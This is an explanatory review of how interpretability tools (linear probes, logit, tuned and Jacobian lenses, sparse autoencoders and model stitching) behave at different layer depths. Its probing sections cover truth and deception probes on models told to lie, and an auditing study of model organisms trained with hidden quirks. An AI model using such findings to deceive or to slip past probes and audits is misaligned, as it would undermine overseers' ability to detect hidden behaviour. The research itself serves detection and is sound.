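# How the reliability of interpretability tools varies with layer depth, and how their failures are reported

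## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to fail at some depths?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network acquires its internal workings from data, and its developers almost never understand them. Many researchers therefore record the numbers that a network computes between input and output, and look for structure in them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, distinguish two approaches. Concept-based methods search the network for an idea that people already have, such as honesty. Mechanistic methods start from the network's parts and try to work out what they compute.

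A modern language model computes its answer in dozens of successive steps, called layers, and a researcher has to choose which ones to examine. A tool that explains the fifth layer well may explain the twentieth poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions proposals to make interpretability part of the formal argument that an advanced AI system is safe. Such an argument would be weak if the tool were unreliable at the layers that matter to it.

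### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers then update that vector one after another. If x(l) is the vector at some token when it reaches layer l, the layer makes two additions to it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

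The attention term brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term is the output of a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model is likely to write next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It carries information between layers without processing it, and whatever one layer writes there persists until another layer cancels it. The stream's vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, and nearly every tool below works on activations. Activations have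 the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply one kind of tool throughout the network and compare the results.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones. Elhage and colleagues expected activations in this kind of bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

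Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer's number alone doesn't show how deep it is in a model. Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers, makes layers comparable across models. Layer 8 has a relative depth of 31% in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, but 25% in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and 67% in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Early, middle and late mean the first, second and last third of a model's layers. In Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered from zero, the early layers are 0 to 8, the middle ones 9 to 17 and the late ones 18 to 25. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) groups the model's early and middle layers in the same way. Because numbering starts at zero, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a relative depth of 12/26, or 46%, but it is the thirteenth layer and its output comes exactly halfway through the model. A difference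 of one layer rarely matters in a deep model, but in GPT-2 Small it changes relative depth by eight percentage points.

### Four families of tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer. Each activation is labeled with some property of the text, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. The trained probe guesses the label for new text, and its score is usually the share of correct guesses. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. A probe errs when it misses a property that the activations contain. It can also err by memorizing its training examples, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the network. A lens is a similar tool that uses a fixed map to turn an activation into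 a ranking of output words. It errs when the ranking misrepresents what the layer has computed.

Stitching joins two trained networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal and Nakkiran (2021) freeze both networks, connect the bottom layers of one (the sender) to the top layers of the other (the receiver), and train only a simple layer in between. If F stands for the sender's bottom layers, g for the joining layer and H for the receiver's top layers, the joined network computes H(g(F(x))). The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that g usually learns either from the correct labels or from the receiver's own outputs. If the joined network performs only slightly worse than the originals, researchers take this as a sign that the two networks represent their inputs similarly. This inference can be wrong. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez,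 Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspect that the joining layer may produce a representation that works in the receiver but differs from the receiver's own. Conversely, a joining layer that is too simple may fail to connect two representations with the same content.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) respond to a different difficulty. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, by overlapping them, so single neurons seldom have a single meaning. An SAE tries to undo the overlap. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, slightly simplified, it takes an activation x and computes

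f = σ(Ex + b), followed by x̂ = Df + c

where f lists the strengths of the latents, the units of a dictionary much larger than the activation itself. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the rest. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of active latents. The researcher gets a short list of active latents, each a candidate feature, and a reconstruction. Either can be wrong: the reconstruction may lose something the model needs, or a latent may correspond to no concept that anybody can name.

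Researchers use circuit methods to look for the components and connections that together produce one behaviour. The main technique is patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, the first prompt might be "the capital of France is" and the second "the capital of Italy is". If a patch from the second run into the first changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the activation at that location matters to the answer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that patching cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers use the results of many patches to identify a circuit, which is a small subset of the network. The circuit is wrong if it does not reproduce the full model's behaviour, leaves out parts that matter, or includes parts that do not.

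### Three standards of success

These errors differ in kind because the tools are built to do different things. The most familiar standard, and the one used to judge probes, is whether a tool's predictions of a known property match the labels people have given the data.

SAEs must first meet another standard, which is to reconstruct the activation accurately. The direct measure is the share of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. An indirect measure is delta loss, the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee insight, however. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting case of an SAE with an infinite dictionary and one active latent at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

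The third standard is predicting what an intervention will do. A researcher who believes that a direction in the activations represents a concept should be able to say how editing along that direction will change the output. This standard applies most directly to circuit methods. Stitching falls somewhere between the second and third standards, since it tests whether one network's activations can replace another's, as judged by the output.

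An invented example shows how much a tool's results can differ between standards at one layer. In this example, the activation at layer 18 of a 26-layer model has three coordinates, p, q and r. Both p and q equal +1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. The two cases are equally common, so p and q each have a variance of 1. r carries something unrelated and has a variance of 98. The later layers use only q to choose the verb, and the score of "are" minus the score of "is" equals 2q.

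- *Known property.* A probe that reads p alone identifies singular and plural subjects without a single mistake.
- *Intervention.* Encouraged by this, the researcher changes p from +1 to −1 and predicts that "are" will give way to "is". The output does not move, because the later layers ignore p.
- *Reconstruction.* An autoencoder that keeps p and r but sets q to zero leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained. Yet with q gone, "is" and "are" score the same, and the model's grammar is lost.

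More text would not have warned the researcher, because p and q always agree in natural sentences and so cannot show which one the model uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Natural prompts show how the output responds only along the directions in which activations vary. If the average edit moves activations outside those directions, then for a broad class of response functions the observations determine neither the size nor the sign of its effect. A researcher with full access to the model can avoid this problem by computing the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. In the example, the gradient is 0 for p and 2 for q.

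A statement that a tool "works at layer 18" is therefore incomplete until it names the standard.

### Three readings of a falling depth profile

A depth profile is a tool's score plotted against the layer where the researcher applies it. Suppose that a linear probe for plural subjects scores 95% at layer 8 and 70% at layer 22. The probe may have become unreliable by layer 22. For example, layer 8 might store the property along a single direction, while layer 22 stores it in the sign of the product of two coordinates. Layer 22 would then still contain the information, but in a form that no linear classifier can recover.

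A tool may also score low at a layer because the layer no longer holds the information. The model may have used it and erased it, or attention may have carried it to another token, where the researcher did not look. In that case the low score is correct, and the tool has not failed. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, limits how much information a layer can hold. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio apply this to networks and conclude that later layers never add information about the input and only make some of it easier to use. The inequality applies to a layer as a whole, so a single token's vector can still gain information when attention brings it in from other tokens.

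Researchers do not always distinguish these two readings. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that the literature takes a low score to mean that the property is either absent or not usable. The difference may matter little to a linguist studying the model, but the two readings lead to opposite judgements about the tool.

Finally, the tool and the information may both be unchanged while the yardstick changes its meaning. Lieberum and colleagues note that the size of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. An activation ten times as large gives a squared error a hundred times as large for the same relative mistake, so raw errors are not comparable across depth. Normalized scores have their own trouble. SAEBench uses one called loss recovered:

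(H* − H0) / (H − H0)

The score is (H0 − H*)/(H0 − H), where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H0 is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose H is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises the loss to 3.4 at each of two layers. If zeros raise the loss to 11 at the first layer, the score there is 7.6/8, or 95%. If they raise it only to 5 at the second, the score is 1.6/2, or 80%. The score is 15 percentage points lower at the second layer, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount at both.

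Interventions raise a similar problem, since an edit at layer 2 of 26 passes through 23 further layers before it reaches the output, while an edit at layer 24 passes through one. In probing, the score can combine several kinds of information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are not ambiguous, so an ordinary probe would score worse on this representation than on plain word vectors, even though the representation holds exactly what context contributes. A part-of-speech score that falls with depth could therefore reflect only the loss of information about word identity. Distinguishing among the possible explanations for the curve requires controls at each layer.

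### "Worse with depth" as a hypothesis

The claim that tools get worse with depth combines three claims: that scores fall, that they fall steadily from early to late layers, and that the tool is the cause. None of these follows from the way a transformer works. The crowding of the residual stream, for example, would suggest a different pattern. At layer 2 of a 50-layer model, there are 8 neurons per stream dimension in the layers so far and 192 in the layers still to come, and near the end these proportions reverse. The middle layers have many neurons both before and after them, so on this argument alone tools should do worst there and recover later.

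Checking the shape of a profile requires testing a tool at many layers, and most tools have been tested at only a few. Compute is one reason, at least for SAEs, which must be trained separately for every layer, whereas probes need little compute. Lieberum and colleagues observed in 2024 that SAE work on modern models normally dealt with a single layer. Their suite covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Even so, its largest dictionaries for the 2B model, with about a million latents, exist only for layers 5, 12 and 19.

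Evaluations often test fewer layers than the tools cover. The main SAEBench suite uses one layer in each of two models, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues call both middle layers, though layer 8 is the start of the last third of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven models at three or four layers each. For Llama 3.1 8B these are layers 8, 16, 21 and 27 of 32, which leaves out everything before 25% and after 84% of the model's depth. A profile with three or four points can also miss a dip between them. Full coverage is the exception, but Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted latents at every layer in seven pairings of a model with an SAE family, 208 layers in all.

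## How well do probes and other readouts work at each depth?

Probes are cheap enough to train at every layer, so a complete depth profile is easy to obtain. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation at one layer and p gives a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts only W and b, while the model itself stays frozen. With just two labels, such as true and false, the formula reduces to a single direction w, and the probe's guess depends on the sign of w·h + b.

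Researchers follow the same procedure at every layer. They run labeled inputs through the model, store the activations, fit a separate probe for each layer on part of the data and score it on the rest. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Differences between layers therefore reflect the activations and the amount of data rather than luck in training.

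### From image classifiers to language models

Alain and Bengio measured how probe error changes with depth in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using probes that predicted the same categories as the network. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the test images. The error fell to 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and to 31% after the last. It rose only once in between, by one percentage point, so this result alone suggests that probes work better with depth.

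However, the result depends on the choice of labels. Training pushes a classifier's last layer to make the labeled categories linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio regard any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. A language model's last layer instead serves to predict the next token. Whether a statement is true may matter to that prediction, but training does not require true and false statements to be linearly separable in the final activations.

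Probe accuracy in language models often peaks in the middle layers. Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements under instructions to be truthful, to deceive or neither, and trained probes to predict the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which built on that work, reports that accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and around layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

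The layer at which probe scores rise most varies by concept and by model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four concepts at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. For each concept, they found the layer with the largest single-layer rise in the average probe score of positive examples. For toxicity, this was late in both models, at layer 22 in Gemma and layer 14 in Llama. For truthfulness, it was layer 14 in Gemma but layer 1 in Llama.

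The probe may not have found a representation of truth at layer 1. The average truthfulness score there was only 0.11, and it did not change when Palit and colleagues removed the features that supposedly produced it. The score is also a dot product, so it grows with the size of the activation as well as with its alignment to the concept. A steep rise in the score therefore does not by itself show a peak in accuracy.

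One of their profiles shows how testing only a few layers can mislead. In Gemma 2 2B, scores for a probe that separates multi-step reasoning from simple recall dropped below their starting value between layers 6 and 14, then recovered at layer 15. Someone who tested only layers 8 and 12 would have concluded that the model does not represent the distinction.

### Choosing the layer for a truth or deception probe

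Researchers usually choose a layer by probing every layer and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. This inflates the reported accuracy if they use the same data to pick the layer and to score it. Suppose that probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 80%, and that the test set contains 200 statements. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 accuracies would be almost six points too high on average, and chance alone would determine which layer it came from. In practice, the probes are tested on the same statements, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Scoring the chosen layer on a separate set of statements removes the bias.

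Practical constraints also affect the choice of layer. Tiwari and colleagues examined their truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because it is next to the accuracy peak and has a ready-made SAE. This is reasonable for a study of one probe, but it means that the availability of published SAEs partly determines which layers researchers study.

Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Sahoo and colleagues (2026) in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task. If all the deceptive examples in a training set share some quirk of wording, the sweep will favor the layer where that quirk is easiest to read. On a new dataset without the quirk, the probe could be less accurate and its best layer could change. Long and colleagues found that representations related to truth change when a model follows instructions to deceive, so even a probe that detects truth in honest answers may not work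 on deceptive ones.

Holding out part of one dataset doesn't test whether the chosen layer works on different kinds of data. Tiwari and colleagues derived their probe direction from half of 1,600 statements and ran their interventions on the other half, which guards against overfitting to particular statements. But both halves used the same kinds of facts and the same instruction to deceive. Long conversations in which a model lies on its own initiative differ much more from the training data, and the only way to know whether the chosen layer still works is to repeat the layer sweep on them.

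### What a high probe score leaves open

A probe can score well on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before training, its random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Random transformations of an image can make it easier to classify, and the probe itself is trained to classify the transformed images.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns, rather than from what the language model has learned. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 17. No language model has learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy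 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Selectivity can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Early activations tend to preserve the identity of each word, which makes it easy for a probe to memorize labels, so accuracy measured without a control can make the early layers look better than they are.

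A selective probe may still detect something that the model never uses, like the probe for plural subjects in the invented example above. Tiwari and colleagues tested for this by intervention. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and used an SAE to split its layer 20 activations into 16,384 latents. They then ranked the latents in two ways:

- *Alignment with the probe.* The score is |w·d|, where w is the probe's direction and d is the direction that the latent adds to the activation.
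- *Influence on the answer.* The score is the average size of the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", taken with respect to the latent's strength.

The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 latents, though chance would have produced fewer than one, and their rank correlation across latents was 0.10.

The researchers next deleted sets of latents by subtracting their contributions from the activation. Deleting 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped it on 27%. Deleting latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only deletions changed the probe's own score more, by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared latents. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not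 due to a general breakdown.

Part of this result follows from the design, since latents chosen partly for their influence on the answer ought to outperform latents chosen without regard to it. The gap was also narrower on held-out statements, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The more useful finding may be that a probe's weights can point toward a latent that is rarely active and so has little effect on the model's behaviour. When the researchers selected 16 latents by combining alignment with how strongly each latent was active, deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost three times as many as deleting the 16 best-aligned latents.

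Deleting the shared latents shifted the model's answers toward "False" whether or not the statements were true, so it did not make the model honest either. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The experiment covers one model and one layer, so it cannot show whether the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses widens with depth.

Palit and colleagues found the same gap at two depths in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 22, deleting features that contribute to the toxicity probe's score but not to the next token cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. The equivalent deletion for truthfulness at layer 14 changed the token in 25% of cases. Because the two tests differ in both depth and concept, this could mean that information in the middle layers still has more influence on the output, or only that the choice of next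 token depends more on truthfulness than on toxicity.

### Three lenses and the layers where they work

Lenses need no labels, because they express an activation in the model's own vocabulary. Let U be the model's final matrix, and let norm be the rescaling that precedes it. Three lenses differ only in what they do to the activation h beforehand:

- logit lens: softmax(U norm(h))
- tuned lens: softmax(U norm(Ah + a))
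- Jacobian lens: softmax(U norm(Jh))

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final matrix to every layer's activations, as though each layer were the last. This works only if all layers use the same coordinates. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the final matrix associates the first with "red" and the second with "blue". If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the logit lens gives "red" when applied before those layers, even though the model will output "blue".

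*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) calls the logit lens "often brittle" and adds a correction for each layer. Each correction is a matrix and a constant vector, trained so that the lens predicts the model's final output as closely as possible. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted that output better than the logit lens.

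At Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different route. Their matrix J is an average of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)

Each entry of J measures how much a small change to one coordinate of h at token t changes one coordinate of the final vector at token t′. This effect is averaged over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. J is not trained to predict the output. The lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text. In the two-coordinate example, J would contain the swap and the lens would give "blue".

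Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where layer 38 is about a third of the way through the model and layer 92 is close to the end. They used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red".

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
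|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Noise | No meaningful readout | Noise |
| 38–58 | Mostly noise | Mostly the eventual output | Intermediate concepts begin to appear |
| 62–92 | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Mostly the eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
| Last few | Next token | Next token | Next token |

All three lenses fail in the early layers, contrary to the hypothesis that tools get worse with depth. The lenses agree most in the last few layers, but there they show little beyond what the model is about to write. The layers useful for seeing intermediate steps therefore lie between these two ranges.

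The tuned lens is a particularly clear example of how a readout can score well without revealing much about the activation it reads. In the early layers, it predicts the output better than the logit lens does, but the difference almost disappeared when Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant a. The early advantage therefore came mostly from this vector, which is the same for every input and captures only which tokens are likely in general.

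Which lens is best also depends on the measure. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the network. The Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts best for all six kinds of prompt, although its lead over the logit lens was modest for two of them. That test counts a concept as recovered if it shows up at any layer, so its totals alone can't be used to compare depths. In a further test on two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions.

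The Jacobian lens does not transfer to every model. The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. With the Jacobian lens, the correct answer's rank was 11,184 at the first of these layers, 405 at the ninth, and in single digits only at the last. Some of this is to be expected, since the Jacobian lens also predicts output poorly on Sonnet 4.5, but it did worse than the logit lens even on the task that was supposed to favor it. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure, because the replication got almost the same result with 150 text sequences as with 30, and Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 prompts to beat the other lenses on their much larger model. GPT-2's small size is a more plausible explanation.

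### Does the early failure lie in the lens or in the model?

Noisy lens readouts in the first third of a model have two possible explanations. The lens may miss concepts that are there, or the early layers may not yet hold any concept in a form that could lead to words. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open.

They did find, using a method that involves no lens, that something in the model changes at the depth where the lens begins to work. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and gradually shifted the blend from one to the other. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The earlier layers could still hold information, since a smoothly varying activation can carry the name of a country.

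The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues that much of the fault is in the lens. The reasoning starts from how one computes J. By the chain rule, and ignoring attention between tokens, the derivative at a given layer is a product with one factor for each later layer:

(I + D(n)) · … · (I + D(l+2)) · (I + D(l+1))

Here l is the layer under study, n is the last layer, I is the identity matrix, and D(k) is the derivative of what layer k adds to the residual stream. The product has more factors for earlier layers, so errors can build up over more steps.

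The R-lens keeps the Jacobian lens's formula but simplifies the derivatives. It treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant, replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with a plain multiplier, and divides credit equally between the two branches of a gated MLP. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its input. They change how the derivatives flow backward but not the model's own computation.

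Concepts appear at much earlier layers with the R-lens than with the Jacobian lens. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. For a question about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On the token "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000. The gains increased with model size and were largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The two smallest models tested, which have different architectures, showed no gain.

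Reading "Japan" from the token "sushi" at layer 2 does not by itself show that the model is working out a capital. The activation there still consists largely of the token itself, and the word "sushi" is associated with Japan in any case. A deletion test partly addresses this problem. On 30 two-step questions, erasing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than erasing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction for nearly every model. When the deletion covered only the first half of the layers, two smaller models were exceptions. So in the larger models, at least some early content affects the answer in a way the Jacobian lens misses.

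The researchers used linear probes to estimate the earliest layer at which a lens could succeed. They trained the probes to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and recorded the first layer where accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens first succeeded much closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did. For landmarks, it succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes, so the estimate is not a strict limit.

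A second repair changes the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, observed that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives but get the same weight in J as the rest. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines these with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. In evaluations they present as preliminary, it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. The filter complicates any comparison of early layers, because removing spurious tokens makes a readout look cleaner without adding information.

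### Layer choice when the answer is unknown

All these tests check whether a tool recovers something the researcher already has in mind. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour has a harder task. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this task using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some unusual behaviour. Theirs had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the topic was military. They varied the training method and compared several tools on OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, at layer 7 in the middle and layers 14 and 15 at the end.

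For the logit lens, they subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and converted the difference into tokens. A language model then judged which of the top 100 tokens related to the quirk, and the score is the total probability of those tokens. Four of the variants show how much it depends on the layer:

| Quirk and training data | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
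| Submarines, chat transcripts | 0.04% | 0.33% | 68.7% |
| Submarines, pairs of better and worse answers | 0.03% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Cake facts, synthetic documents | 0.02% | 0.42% | 2.4% |
| Italian food, quirk worked into the original training data | 2.4% | 0.27% | 0.01% |

The submarine models fit the pattern in which lenses fail at early layers and recover at later ones. The Italian food models seem to reverse it, with six of the seven variants scoring highest at layer 7. However, Szablewski and colleagues count those scores as noise, because only some submarine models scored above the noise floor at that layer. They estimated the floor by applying the judge for each quirk to models trained on the other quirks. It may be too high for Italian food, because it is based partly on the cake models, whose vocabulary could easily overlap with that of Italian food.

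The results at layer 15 are strong because it is the model's last layer, where the lens directly shows how training changed the model's next-token predictions. An auditor with access to both models' output probabilities could see much the same thing without examining their internals.

Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did well at both layers tested, 7 and 14. Their performance often differed greatly between the two layers, but neither layer was consistently better.

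For steering, the researchers amplified the activation difference and added it back into the model while it responded to unrelated prompts. A second language model read the resulting text and tried to guess the quirk. Steering worked considerably better at layer 7 than at later layers for the Italian food quirk, but the later layers worked better for the submarine quirk. Both sets of models share the same architecture and starting point, so the best layer depended on the quirk, which an auditor does not know. The main results report each tool's best score among the tested layers, with the breakdown by layer in an appendix. An auditor who had to choose one layer in advance could expect to do worse than those scores.

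## At which depths can two networks be stitched together, and what does success prove?

Stitching feeds activations from one network, the sender, into the later layers of another, the receiver. Unlike probes and lenses, which read information out of a network, stitching tests whether the receiver's remaining layers can use the activations. To measure one point of a depth profile, researchers connect the output of the sender's layer i to the input of the receiver's layer j + 1 through a joining layer. They train only this layer, then compare the joined network with the intact receiver on new data. The joining layer is usually an affine map, g(h) = Mh + m, which converts the sender's activations to vectors of the same length as the receiver's layer-j activations.

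The map applies the same M and m at every token of a transformer, or at every position in an image, so it can't move information between positions. It has to be simple, because a powerful map could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. Bansal and Nakkiran call the stitched network's increase in error over the intact receiver the stitching penalty. A penalty of zero means that the sender's layers can replace the receiver's without increasing the error.

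### Early results: a low penalty at every layer

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Bansal and Nakkiran report that Lenc and Vedaldi found some early layers of a network trained on pictures of places to be compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

In 2021, Bansal and Nakkiran extended the method across the full depth of networks. They used six architectures and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to train pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When they cut both networks at the same layer, the penalty stayed within about three percentage points at every depth. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it stayed within five points when one network had learned from labels and the other mostly without them. According to Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Adrián Csiszárik and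 colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that networks trained on the same task under different settings can be joined with minimal loss.

Taken at face value, these profiles show no decline with depth. Bansal and Nakkiran did find declines where one would expect them. An untrained sender had a high penalty, especially at later layers, where its random weights replace more of the receiver. Senders trained on poor labels, such as "animal" or "object" instead of the ten classes, matched a normal sender only in the first half of the network. In both cases the worse score at later layers is correct, because the sender lacks something the receiver needs.

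### Two ways to train the map

With F, g and H as before, and R for the receiver's own bottom layers, the two main training objectives are:

- *Task training.* Choose g to minimize the average of loss(H(g(F(x))), y), where y is the correct label or the receiver's own output.
- *Direct matching.* Choose g to minimize the average of ‖g(F(x)) − R(x)‖, the distance between the translated activation and the one the receiver would have computed itself.

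Task training rewards any activation that leads to the right answer, whether or not the receiver would produce it. Direct matching doesn't use the answer and gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most. In the invented example with coordinates p, q and r, direct matching would mainly reproduce r, which accounts for 98% of the variance but has no effect on the verb. It might reproduce q poorly and lose the grammar. Hernandez and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for the low accuracy of their directly matched maps, which they trained for thirty rounds, compared with four for the task-trained maps.

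Direct matching can therefore miss a real similarity, while task training can find one that doesn't exist.

### Late layers that fit into early ones

The first strong sign of a problem with task training came from stitching layers at different depths. Hernandez and colleagues took 16 small image classifiers with 10 to 18 layers and joined every block of each to every block of the others. Each sender layer fitted all the receiver layers at the same or a smaller relative depth, with accuracy near 90%, although they had expected it to fit one or two at a similar depth. So the output of a sender's last block could replace the output of a receiver's first. Joining an early sender layer to a late receiver layer mostly failed.

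One possible explanation is that late layers keep far more detail about the image than researchers usually assume. The other, which Hernandez and colleagues call the hacking hypothesis, is that the map gives the receiver something other than the receiver's own representation. They measured how far the task-trained activations were from the expected ones. The distances usually suggested hacking, but not consistently enough to settle which explanation is right.

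Balogh and Jelasity tested the idea more directly. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, with eight blocks, and a small vision transformer, with twelve. They then asked which layer each method rates as most similar to a given layer. Within one network, the answer should be the layer itself. Between two copies, it should be the layer in the same position. The table gives the share of correct answers:

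| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two copies, ResNet | Two copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task training, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity initialized every map by direct matching, which passes this check perfectly, so training on the task must have moved the map away from the right answer. Direct matching did better than task training, though on two copies of the transformer neither method did much better than guessing.

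They then built a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. With task training, the joined network was accurate, but the detector could usually separate its activations completely from normal ones. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. Toward the end of the ResNets, and often in the transformers, even joining corresponding layers produced abnormal activations. With direct matching, joined networks with high accuracy also had normal activations. A low penalty from task training is therefore least trustworthy in the late layers, which the flat profiles of 2021 could not show.

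### How success can be the failure

A classifier's late layers tend to gather images of the same class into a cluster. With ten classes, the stitching map mostly has to place ten cluster centers. In a space of nine or more dimensions, an affine map can send ten points in general position to any ten targets, including points that the receiving network classifies correctly. Stitching can therefore succeed without any other similarity between the networks. This would also explain why late layers can be stitched into early ones, since the late layers' clusters are already well separated.

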